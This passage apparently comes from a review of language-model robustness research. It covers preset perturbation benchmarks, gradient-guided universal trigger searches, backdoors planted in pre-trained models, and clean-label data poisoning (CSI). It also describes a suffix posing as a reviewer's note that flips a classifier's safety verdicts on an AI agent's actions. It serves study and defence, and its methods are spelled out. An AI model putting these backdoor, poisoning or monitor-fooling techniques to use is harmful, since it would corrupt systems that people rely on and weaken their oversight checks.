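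With a clean instruction, telling words in the sample, such as "lazy" in a negative review, received high scores. When DeepWordBug produced the misspelling "Qetermine", the high score moved from the word "awful" to the misspelt word. The researchers concluded that perturbations draw the model's focus away from the text it should classify. They based this on a handful of examples, chosen because the answer had changed. In another example, the phrase "and true is true" turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the scores shifted towards the name of the correct label. Since the scores shift both when answers get worse and when they improve, a shift alone does not explain why a model fails.

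### Preset changes to the question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 kinds of change to questions from existing benchmarks, with no search for harmful versions. The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing stop words (common words such as "the"), extra spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces within the text, merged words and split words.
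- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Augmentation:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** a new version by GPT-4o that changes the vocabulary, the syntax or whatever GPT-4o chooses.

Some of these perturbations are heavy at their default settings. The typo generator uses a probability of 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character. The space generator adds one to ten spaces after each character with probability 0.1, so a 200-character question receives about 20 gaps.

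The main tests use six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA, MMLU (academic subjects from law to computer science) and GPQA (graduate-level questions). The researchers define a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. Three experts and GPT-5 checked the four riskiest changes: typos, missing stop words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged that five of 2,400 altered questions failed to preserve meaning, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. It agreed with the experts in 94% of the cases that both had judged. The five failures involved details such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

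This check is stronger than PromptRobust's, but the judges saw each altered question next to its original, which makes a garbled word easy to read. The tested models received only the altered version.

The next table shows zero-shot accuracy on the clean questions, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the percentage points lost under four of the changes. A negative loss means accuracy improved.

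| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 4.28 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 4.50 | 0.77 | 4.83 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 1.47 | 4.64 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 1.23 | 16.47 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 2.49 | 7.17 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 5.49 | 6.65 | 0.83 |
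| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 5.56 | 10.51 | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.32 | 9.42 | 21.61 | −2.73 |

For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the change that did the most damage. The worst word-level loss was 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.32 for GPT-5 and 9.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude from figures like these that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. This is right in points, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama, lost a much larger share of its clean score (22%) than Claude Opus 4.5 (8%) or GPT-5 (13%).

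The figures are also imprecise. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the loss was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. These intervals overlap so much that the study does not establish which model is more robust to word-level changes.

The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because many evaluators use that setting to save computation. Its clean score was lower than that of Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model, so the results reflect GPT-5 in a low-compute setting rather than its full ability. The version tested dates from August 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

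Padding was the most damaging change for several open models and almost harmless for the commercial ones. Some of the drop in scores probably comes from models failing to answer in the required format, since an answer counts only if the model puts a letter inside a special tag. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%, well below what guessing would score on questions with four or five options. Quotation marks do not make a question that much harder, so the model must often have failed to give an answer in the required format.

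### Rankings, code and combined changes

Benchmarks are often used to rank models, and Romanou and colleagues tested whether a perturbation changes the ranking. For each benchmark, they ranked the six open models on clean questions and again after applying one kind of perturbation. The order differed in 63% of cases.

Some formatting changes altered the ranking of the models more than others. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for two identical rankings, and for six models it falls to 0.94 when two neighbours swap places. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, a slightly larger effect than one such swap. Line breaks gave 0.63 and quotation marks 0.67, about the same effect as the top model falling to fourth place. A one-point lead on a clean benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but a 20-point lead usually remains after these changes.

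Two further benchmarks require the model to write out its answer. On HumanEval, where a program must pass a set of tests, word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the changes into their code, producing lines that cannot run, such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", though the logic was often still correct. It is doubtful that these changes preserve the task, because a space inside a function's name matters more in a program than a space inside a word does in an English sentence. The checks that the changes preserved meaning covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks.

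On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, padding lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Augmentation raised Llama's score to 65.6%.

Combining two changes usually hurt performance more than making only one. On MMLU, some pairs reduced the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B by about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which change came first.

### Reasoning as a remedy

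Romanou and colleagues tested only one remedy, chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tried it on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, missing stop words and runs of spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The difference of 0.41 points is statistically significant but small. It is a 15% reduction in the loss, not the 17% that the paper states.

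The same model's clean accuracy was more than 13 points higher in this test than in the main results, possibly in part because the researchers dropped every question for which they could not extract an answer. If so, unreadable answers may also have inflated the losses in the main results.

Perturbations also lowered the average grade that GPT-5 gave the written reasoning, by about two points on a scale of 0 to 100. Higher grades were associated with more correct answers, so the researchers suggested that reasoning helps only when the perturbation leaves it intact.

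### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that answers the same 75% of questions correctly every time from one that also scores 75% but whose answers flip whenever the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the results into two parts.

Suppose a benchmark has several items (questions), and the model answers every item in the same number of variants. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p(i) be the share of variants in which the model gets item i right, and let m be the average of p(i) over all items, which is the overall accuracy. Then

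- total variance = m(1 − m);
- item part = the average of (p(i) − m)²;
- prompt part = the average of p(i)(1 − p(i)).

The item part is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and the prompt part is large when answers to the same item are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Let q be the average of p(i)². The item part is q − m² and the prompt part is m − q, so they add up to m − m², which equals the total, m(1 − m).

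Take two items in four variants each. The model gets the first item right all four times and the second item right twice.

- p(1) = 1, p(2) = 0.5 and m = 0.75.
- Total variance: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- Item part: (0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 2 = 0.0625.
- Prompt part: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.125.

The prompt part is two thirds of the total. If the model had got the second item wrong all four times, the prompt part would be zero.

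A model's brittleness score is the variance due to the prompt divided by the total variance, with each summed over all benchmarks before dividing. The score was about one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. A similar score calculated for each benchmark exceeded one half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four.

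The prompt share of the variance can be high even when perturbations cause few wrong answers. Suppose a model gets nine items right in every variant and a tenth item right in three variants out of four. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, yet the prompt part is 77% of the variance, because the items barely differ in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues explain the results on MMLU and GPQA the same way: many models are now similarly good at these benchmarks, so sensitivity to wording makes up more of the remaining variance. On a benchmark as hard as GPQA, guessing could have the same effect, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different letter for each variant, and the formula counts this as prompt sensitivity.

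The score also includes ordinary randomness. The researchers ran each variant once, so they could not tell an answer that changed because of a typo from one that would have changed anyway. They therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound. Harsher perturbations also raise every model's score.

### Realistic typos in twelve languages

The typos in most robustness tests are not very lifelike. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing on each language's keyboard. It can replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, insert a letter, omit one, or swap two adjacent letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. Longer words receive more typos, and numbers receive none. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural,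 compared with 4.8 for a generator that ignored the keyboard. There was no significant difference in Arabic.

The realism of the typos affected measured accuracy. When the number of typos was 40% of the number of words, Gemma 3 4B solved 42.7% of a set of mathematical problems with typos from MulTypo and 26.0% with typos from the simpler generator. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained realistic typos. At a rate of 10%, the two generators gave almost the same accuracy on a sentence-pair task, so the effect depends on the task and the amount of noise. The gap at 40% is still a reason to doubt that heavy random typos, like those in Brittlebench, show how much accuracy a model loses with real users.

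The main experiment covered 18 open models from three families, in their base and instruction-tuned versions (instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow instructions). The researchers added typos to the test items but not to the instructions. The table shows the performance drop rate of the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
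|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the families. In the Qwen family the largest model lost the same share as the smallest.

Losses also varied by language. Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but gained 2.0% in English, and Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, which holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost 5.6% in English and less than that in French, German, Russian and Arabic. Comparisons between languages are rough because not every data set exists in every language.

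Accuracy fell most on tasks that require several steps. Qwen's accuracy on math problems fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate, whereas its results on sentence pairs barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. A misreading early in a calculation carries through to the answer, while a classification may depend on only a few words.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' findings seem to contradict PromptRobust. Adding worked examples raised accuracy but left the gap between clean and noisy text almost the same, and instruction-tuned models lost as much accuracy as basic ones, or more. PromptRobust had found that examples reduced the damage, and that the chat version of Llama 2 withstood attacks better than the basic version. The results may differ because PromptRobust put the errors in the instruction, while Zhao and colleagues put them in the question. Worked examples and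 instruction tuning can help a model work out its task when the instruction is damaged, but they cannot restore a word missing from the question.

### Code

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered three parts of a programming prompt: the description of the task, the code already written, and the comments in that code. In each part they changed characters, words, or whole sentences and statements. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks, and judged the resulting programs by running tests on them. They tested models from the CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3 families.

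Changes to words harmed performance the most, changes to sentences harmed it the least, and changes to characters had mixed effects. PromptRobust found broadly the same order on very different tasks. Llama 3, a general model, was more robust in some tests than CodeLlama, a version of Llama specialised for programming. Training on code evidently does not guarantee robustness to altered code or altered descriptions.

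Liu and colleagues point out that meaning is harder to preserve in code than in prose. Inconsistently renaming a variable or indenting a line can introduce an error. As with Brittlebench's results on HumanEval, a test may therefore fail because the input was broken rather than because the model misread it.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 figures cannot be subtracted

In 2023, PromptRobust reported an average drop rate of 0.33 for its most harmful attack. In 2026, Brittlebench reported that the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 8% of its clean score. This difference does not establish that models have become four times as robust.

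Searches find larger accuracy losses than preset perturbations mainly because a search looks for the most harmful change it can find, while a preset perturbation is chosen without regard to its effect on the model. Suppose an instruction allows 100 different typos, of which 95 have no effect and five lower accuracy by 30 points. A typo picked at random lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on average, while a thorough search would find one that lowers it by 30, and both figures are correct for the same model and instruction.

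The word attacks in PromptRobust chose synonyms for how much they lowered performance, and they were the most damaging attacks in the benchmark. GPT-4o's vocabulary changes in Brittlebench are similar edits, but they were not selected for harm. Seven of the eight models did not lose as much as one point, and two of those seven improved. GPT-4o also writes more fluently than a word-by-word attack, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised wording may make questions easier for a model.

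The amount of search varies even within PromptRobust, since StressTest and CheckList only add ready-made text. The low drop rates for added text may partly reflect this weaker search, so they do not prove that models handle irrelevant sentences better than synonyms. But search cannot be the whole explanation, because translation did considerable damage without a word-by-word search. Brittlebench also involves some selection, since it reports the worst change in each group, but choosing the worst of six is a very small search compared with PromptRobust's word-by-word attacks.

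The two benchmarks also differ in what they alter, in their tasks and models, and in their units. PromptRobust reports a share of the clean score, while Brittlebench reports percentage points. The units are easy to convert, but the other differences would remain. Measuring progress since 2023 would require running the same search on old and new models, or applying the same preset changes to both.

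## Trigger experiments on prompt-based language models

A word-substitution attack needs a new search for every text because the words that matter differ between texts, whereas a universal trigger is a single phrase that is found once and inserted into every text. Wallace and colleagues introduced these triggers for language models in 2019. Their search requires access to the finished model's parameters and usually looks for a phrase that makes the model predict one particular wrong label.

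In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran this search on a sentiment classifier that labelled 91.0% of positive film reviews correctly. Putting a three-word trigger in front of each review reduced accuracy to 8.6%. Writing "bad" three times reduced it only to 37.8%, so the search found a considerably stronger trigger than this obvious guess.

In later experiments on prompt-based fine-tuning, the attacker no longer needed access to the finished model. The attacker searched for a trigger on a public pre-trained model, and that trigger misled models that other people had fine-tuned from it.

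### How a gradient guides the search

Let e be the vector of the current token in the trigger, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss at that position, which gives the direction in which a small change to e raises the loss fastest. The estimated effect of the swap is

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose e = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, −2). A replacement with the vector (3, 0) differs from e by (2, 0), so the estimate is +1. For (1, −1) the difference is (0, −1) and the estimate is +2, while for (2, 1) it is −1.5. The attacker would try (1, −1) first.

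A single gradient gives an estimated score for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so the search inserts the tokens with the best scores and measures the actual loss.

The search also uses beam search, which keeps several triggers at once, because the best trigger after one swap may not lead to the best final phrase. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps five. At each position, the search tries five replacement tokens for each trigger, measures the 25 new triggers and the five old ones on a batch of 16 sentences, and keeps the best five. With 512 sentences and five positions, this takes at most 4,800 measurements (32 batches × 5 positions × 30 triggers). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 five-token triggers, so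 the search measures only a tiny share.

### Triggers found on an untouched model

Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large using only sentences from Wikipedia, without access to labels or the later tasks. They hid one word in each sentence and looked for a trigger that made the model least likely to fill the blank correctly. To imitate a prompt template, they put the blank near the beginning or end of the text and the trigger within a few words of it.

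They then applied prompt-based fine-tuning to the same model for six classification tasks, with 16 examples per label, or 64 for the harder fake-review and fake-news tasks. Each task had four templates. Two contained a few words, and two had only a blank, placed before or after the text.

The attack success rate in the next table is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label changes under at least one of three triggers. Three attempts make success easier, so the researchers also gave random words three attempts. The backdoors are a set of six single tokens, and all other triggers have five tokens. The triggers found by search are the versions made for a particular order of blank and text.

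| Task | Clean accuracy | Random words | Searched triggers | Same triggers on BERT-large | Planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9% | 17.7% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 99.7% |
| Fake news | 76.8% | 12.8% | 61.8% | 47.7% | 99.8% |
| Hate speech | 81.8% | 29.2% | 51.1% | 47.6% | 99.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.7% | 8.1% | 43.7% | 18.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 85.5% | 33.0% | 62.6% | 49.4% | 99.9% |
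| News topics | 87.1% | 5.6% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Average | 83.8% | 17.7% | 49.9% | 41.3% | 99.5% |

The triggers found by search changed about half of the correct answers, nearly three times as many as random words did. Three-token triggers changed 36% on average. Results depended heavily on the template, with a standard deviation of 38 points across the four templates on news topics. Triggers were less effective when the template contained words than when it was only a blank, and also when the model was tuned on more examples.

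The fifth column shows the results when Xu and colleagues used the RoBERTa triggers against models tuned from BERT-large. The average fell by less than nine points, but they did not report results for random words on BERT, so it is unclear how much of the 41.3% is due to the search.

Many of the triggers look like leftovers from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa learned false associations from poorly cleaned web text. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, since the triggers also worked on BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia.

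### Why blank-filling carries the weakness over

RoBERTa fills in a blank by computing a vector at that position and converting it into word probabilities. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps both steps, and training on a few dozen examples changes them only slightly. A phrase that distorted the vector before fine-tuning will therefore probably still distort it afterwards.

Conventional fine-tuning adds an output layer that predicts the label from a different vector, that of a special token representing the whole text. Xu and colleagues used the pre-trained model to search for triggers that moved this vector as far as possible. Against conventionally fine-tuned models, the five-token triggers succeeded on an average of 9.3% of correctly labelled texts, compared with 7.0% for random words.

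Plots of the vectors fit the explanation. In the prompt-based models, a trigger found by search usually moved the blank's vector a long way. In the conventional models, the trigger hardly moved the special token's vector. Fine-tuning moved that vector drastically, so what the attacker had learned about its old position no longer applied. The plots reduce 1,024 dimensions to two and don't prove that these shifts cause the errors.

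The finding is also limited to resistance against triggers that an attacker prepares on the pre-trained model. Arockiaraj and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that had no prompt, and it failed badly because their search used the classifier's own gradients.

### Backdoors planted in the pre-trained model

In the other setting that Xu and colleagues studied, the attacker controls the pre-trained model and publishes a version with hidden rules in it. They chose six rare tokens as triggers and assigned a fixed target vector to each. They then continued pre-training on 30,000 sentences for one pass, minimising

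L = L(ordinary blank-filling) + L(backdoor),

where the backdoor loss is the average distance between the vector at the blank and the target vector when a trigger is present. The model goes on filling blanks normally in other texts.

This attacker does not know which labels a later user will choose, so they cannot tie a trigger to a label in advance. The six target vectors form three opposite pairs, v and −v, and vectors from different pairs are at right angles. Suppose a positive value of d · v means "good" and a negative value means "bad", for some vector d that reflects the label words. Then d · (−v) has the opposite sign, so one vector in each pair leads to "good" and the other to "bad". Real output layers are more complicated, but this is presumably why the spread of vectors works. The attacker can find out which trigger gives which label by trying them on the finished model.

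Almost every attack succeeded, and tuning with 128 examples per label did not remove the backdoors. Clean accuracy stayed close to an untouched model's (83.8% compared with 85.9% on fake reviews), so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoors. However, the attack requires someone to download the altered model.

### Removing words that don't fit

A trigger is unrelated to the text around it, which can help a defender detect it. Xu and colleagues used GPT2-large to calculate perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Their filter deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity of the text.

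The filter cut the success rate of the five-token triggers from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech and from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, respectively, because it deletes unusual words that belong to the text. Backdoors still succeeded on 87.9% and 79.7% of texts. One rare token left after filtering is enough to set off a backdoor, while a five-token trigger may stop working if the filter removes part of it.

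These triggers took no account of the filter. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, changed the search so that the tokens of a trigger fit together better. They minimise

L(t) = L(attack) + α · L(fit).

The attack term is low when the model fills the blank wrongly. The fit term is the negative average probability of each trigger token given the ones before it, so it is low when the tokens form a likely sequence. The weight α balances the two terms, and with α = 0 the method reduces to the earlier attack. The formula does not make the trigger fit the review, since the same phrase has to go into every text.

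With RoBERTa-large on the same six tasks, the best setting for each task had an attack success rate above 70%, and close to 100% on news topics and both sets of film reviews. On every task, at least one value of α beat the earlier attack. However, Xu and Wang compared the best of several values with a single baseline, which favours their method, so the gain in strength is less certain than the gain in fit.

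To measure naturalness, the researchers asked ChatGPT which of two altered texts read better. With five-token triggers, it chose LinkPrompt's text in 74–93% of comparisons, depending on the task. With three-token triggers, it chose LinkPrompt's text only 52% of the time on news topics. The competing triggers were scraps of web-page text, and the researchers concede that people still found LinkPrompt's triggers unnatural.

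They also tested a perplexity filter, this time one that deletes a word only if doing so lowers perplexity by more than a threshold. On SST-2, it lowered the success rate of the older five-token triggers by 21.1 points to 41.6%, and that of LinkPrompt's triggers by 20.6 points to 54.8%. Some of the weaker LinkPrompt triggers became more successful after filtering, possibly because the filter deleted useful words from the review. Clean accuracy fell by 9.8 points on SST-2 and 15.9 on hate speech, a large loss for a defence that leaves about half of the attacks working.

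Arockiaraj and colleagues instead tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. They repeated the trigger search 100 times, retraining the classifier after each search on reviews with the new triggers in front. Its accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss on clean text, but it still mislabeled more than half of those reviews.

### Transfer to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

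Xu and Wang tested triggers found on RoBERTa against other models. On BERT-large, the fit term strengthened five-token triggers on all six tasks if α was well chosen, but it weakened three-token triggers on five of the six. LinkPrompt triggers also reduced the accuracy of Llama 2, tuned for each task through a small set of added parameters, much more than random triggers did.

They could not tune GPT-3.5, so they gave it the task as an instruction with two examples and inserted a five-token trigger into the text. The trigger changed 23.8% of its correct answers on SST-2 and between 39.9% and 64.2% on the other tasks. The highest figure was on fake news, where GPT-3.5's clean accuracy was 54.9%, barely better than guessing between two labels. A model this close to chance may change its answer after almost any edit, and they did not test random words to measure this effect. The SST-2 result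 is more informative because clean accuracy was 92.5%.

### What happens with newer models

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested triggers on four instruction-tuned models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). On nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, a trigger from Wallace and colleagues' method barely changed the average score, which rose by 0.4 points. GCG, a related gradient search that other researchers developed for jailbreaks, lowered scores by 24.3 points, so the first result does not show that newer models resist fixed phrases.

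Wu and colleagues' own attack lowered scores by 40.2 points, although its search never saw a benchmark question. It works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary instruction and record the token with which it would most probably begin its answer.
2. Have a smaller language model propose a phrase of up to 32 tokens, and append it to the instruction.
3. Score the phrase by how much it lowers the log-probability of the recorded token.
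4. Train the smaller model to propose phrases with higher scores, using 14,824 instructions.
5. Keep the phrase with the highest score and add it unchanged to every benchmark question.

The average loss was 66.5 points for Qwen and 20.5 for Llama. The loss depends on the model that proposes the phrases as well as the model under attack. With five other proposers, Qwen's loss ranged from 8.5 to 30.2 points.

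In a sample of 250 failures per model, only Llama's were mostly well-formed wrong answers. Qwen's answers broke off almost at once in 88.0% of its failures, and Mistral produced long text unrelated to the task in 96.8% of its failures. Some phrases may have been instructions to do something else, such as give a shorter reply, in which case the task has changed. Wu and colleagues intend to show the phrases only to vetted researchers, so most readers cannot check whether this happened.

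*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, without access to its parameters. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The search randomly edits a short suffix, queries Jev on ten documents, and keeps the suffixes that most raise the probability of a wrong "no". It produced one suffix for each of nine data sets. Of 264 new documents that Jev had answered correctly and confidently, these suffixes flipped the answers for 114 (43%), while a neutral note flipped none.

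Jev takes its question as part of the input, so one model can handle many tasks. When Liu and colleagues moved a suffix to a different data set with a different question, it flipped 18% of documents on average. One suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, flipped at least 90% of documents on five other data sets. Xu and colleagues found similar transfer between tasks, but their tasks used different models with a common origin, whereas Jev uses the same finished model for every task.

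### Whether an inserted phrase preserves meaning

Replacing a word with a synonym can change what a text claims, as replacing "some" with "many" did in the sentence pair about balconies. A trigger is added to the text and leaves every original word in place. If the trigger is gibberish, it gives a reader no reason to change the label, so it can be less likely than a synonym to make the original label wrong. But readers will notice it, because the text no longer reads naturally. Nonsense triggers test whether a model can ignore meaningless text, while synonym attacks test whether it recognises the same meaning in different words.

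However, searches often find triggers that have meaning. Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for triggers that were more grammatical and got short strings of abuse or praise. A positive review that opens with an insult to the film is at least ambiguous, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect reasonable readings of the altered text. They also tested sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. Adding the single word "nobody" lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 0.1%, but "nobody" can turn a true statement into a false one.

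Triggers that fit the text better also risk changing its correct label. Some of LinkPrompt's triggers consist of words about games consoles or space exploration, which could change the correct answer in the one task of six that classifies news as politics, sports, business or technology. Leftover web-page text in a trigger could also count as evidence in fake-news detection, since a reader might judge an article by the kind of site it seems to come from. Xu and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts, so the share of such cases is unknown.

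Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem before the search by banning words that name the subject of the question. For a question about sport, the suffix could not contain "sport", "team" or "league", so an article about football would still be about football with the suffix added. The ban works less well for judgements than for topics. In a test where Jev classified the recorded actions of an AI agent as safe or unsafe, the suffix was a note claiming that a reviewer had found them safe. It flipped 9 of 30 verdicts. The actions had not changed, but a person might also give weight to such a note.

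### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the examples used for tuning. In the usual version, the attacker adds a trigger to some negative reviews and relabels them "positive". Anyone who reads these examples can see that the labels are wrong. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to positive reviews, so every label is correct, but the model can still learn to associate the trigger with "positive".

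ProAttack, an earlier clean-label method, uses an ordinary instruction as the trigger. In *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that similar instructions also activate the backdoor. On SST-2, four variants that a user might innocently write produced the attacker's label for 78–99% of the reviews that should have received the other label, so ordinary use would soon expose such a backdoor.

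The known remedy for false alarms is to add parts of the trigger instruction to examples of every label, which teaches the model to react only to the whole instruction. This reduced false alarms but also weakened the attack. When the attacker altered 2% of the examples or fewer, the attack's success rate dropped to about 20%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness to competition. A glowing review already explains its own label, so the model has little need to learn the trigger. Their method, CSI, therefore picks examples whose own words point least clearly to the target label. It trains a clean model and calculates, for each example x,

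ΔL(x) = score of the target label − average score of the other labels,

using the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. A review with scores of 4.0 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative" has a difference of 3.0, and one with 2.1 and 1.9 has a difference of 0.2. CSI adds its trigger to the second. It also has a language model write candidate instructions and keeps the one that most inclines the clean model towards the target label.

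With BERT and 10% of the examples altered, CSI succeeded on every attacked text in three data sets. Its false-trigger rate, the share of non-target texts that get the attacker's label when given a similar instruction, was 7.6% on SST-2, compared with 76.0% for ProAttack. An untouched model made the same error on about 10% of these texts. With 1% of the examples altered, CSI still succeeded on 85% of attacked texts.

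An ablation test added the parts of the method one at a time. With full training data, choosing the examples raised success from 30.7% to 77.3%. With few examples to choose from, it raised success only from 40.4% to 53.3%. Adding the designed instruction raised success to 100% in both settings.

A filter for odd words is unlikely to stop this attack. CSI's trigger raised the perplexity of SST-2 texts by 12 on average, while the rare tokens of Xu and colleagues raised it by 73. However, Xie and colleagues did not test any defence.

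### What access each attack needs

| Attack | Needed to prepare the trigger | What the attacker alters beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' triggers | Parameters of the finished model | Nothing |
| Searched triggers of Xu and colleagues; LinkPrompt | Parameters of a public pre-trained model, plain text | Nothing |
| Wu and colleagues' phrases | Token probabilities from the finished model, unlabelled instructions | Nothing |
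| Liu and colleagues' suffixes | Several thousand trial suffixes sent to the service, with probabilities returned | Nothing |
| Backdoors of Xu and colleagues | Means to retrain a model and get others to use it | The pre-trained model |
| CSI | Examples for the task, a clean model trained on them | The text of some tuning examples |

Xie and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing nothing about the later task or its data, but CSI selects its examples by training on that data. The table lists the access the method requires, which is much greater than the access they describe.

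All these attackers must also get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. Most can do this by writing the review or document. CSI's trigger, however, replaces the normal instruction, which someone who only posts reviews does not control. Such an attacker would have to persuade the operator to adopt the trigger as the instruction, or hope that it still works inside the review, which the experiments did not test.

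## Controlled comparisons of prompting with conventional fine-tuning

The trigger phrases that Xu and colleagues found on a pre-trained model misled prompt-based models far more often than conventionally fine-tuned ones. But when the attacker replaces words instead of inserting a phrase, the prompt-based model is often more robust.

### Word substitution with the full training set

In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) trained all of a model's parameters on the whole training set, either with a prompt or with a new output layer. The prompt-based model filled the blank in four templates, such as "The statement is ___", and averaged each label word's scores across the templates. The conventional model computed the label from the vector of the special token that represents the whole text.

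The experiments used SST-2 and four other data sets: AG News (news topics), DBPedia14 (14 topics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same). The four attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the word-replacing part of TextBugger, and a search for harmful misspellings. The attacks queried the finished models on up to 1,000 test texts per data set. They could change at most 30% of the words in AG News texts and 10% in texts from the other data sets.

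The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base averaged over the four attacks. The last two columns give results for models that also had a simple form of adversarial training, which shifts the vectors of the input words in the direction that raises the loss and trains the model on the shifted vectors.

| Data set | Conventional | Prompt-based | Conventional, adversarial training | Prompt-based, adversarial training |
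|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| AG News | 65.2% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 78.2% |
| BoolQ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 59.5% |
| DBPedia14 | 62.7% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 87.0% |
| MRPC | 51.1% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 61.3% |

Without adversarial training, prompting raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 percentage points over conventional fine-tuning. Clean accuracy differed by no more than 1.4 points, so better overall classification does not explain the gain. Accuracy under attack rose by 6.3 points for BERT-base on three data sets and by 7.1 points for GPT-2 on two data sets and two attacks. However, GPT-2's clean accuracy on BoolQ also rose by 11.5 points, which makes that result hard to interpret as a gain in robustness.

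Raman and colleagues also report that prompting alone beat conventional models with defences based on adversarial training by 3.5 points. The lead shrinks to 2.7 points when prompting is compared with the best defence in each of the 12 main tests, and on SST-2 misspellings it was only 0.1 points. But prompting took about twice the computation of standard training, while the earlier defences took five to ten times as much as standard training.

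Some of the attacks changed the correct answer. Graduate students labelled 83 original BoolQ texts and 167 altered ones that the adversarially trained prompt-based model had got wrong. They gave the expected answer for 85% of the originals and 74% of the altered texts. The model's score therefore probably understates its robustness somewhat, but the same may be true of the conventional models, whose altered texts the students did not see.

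### Separating the two proposed causes

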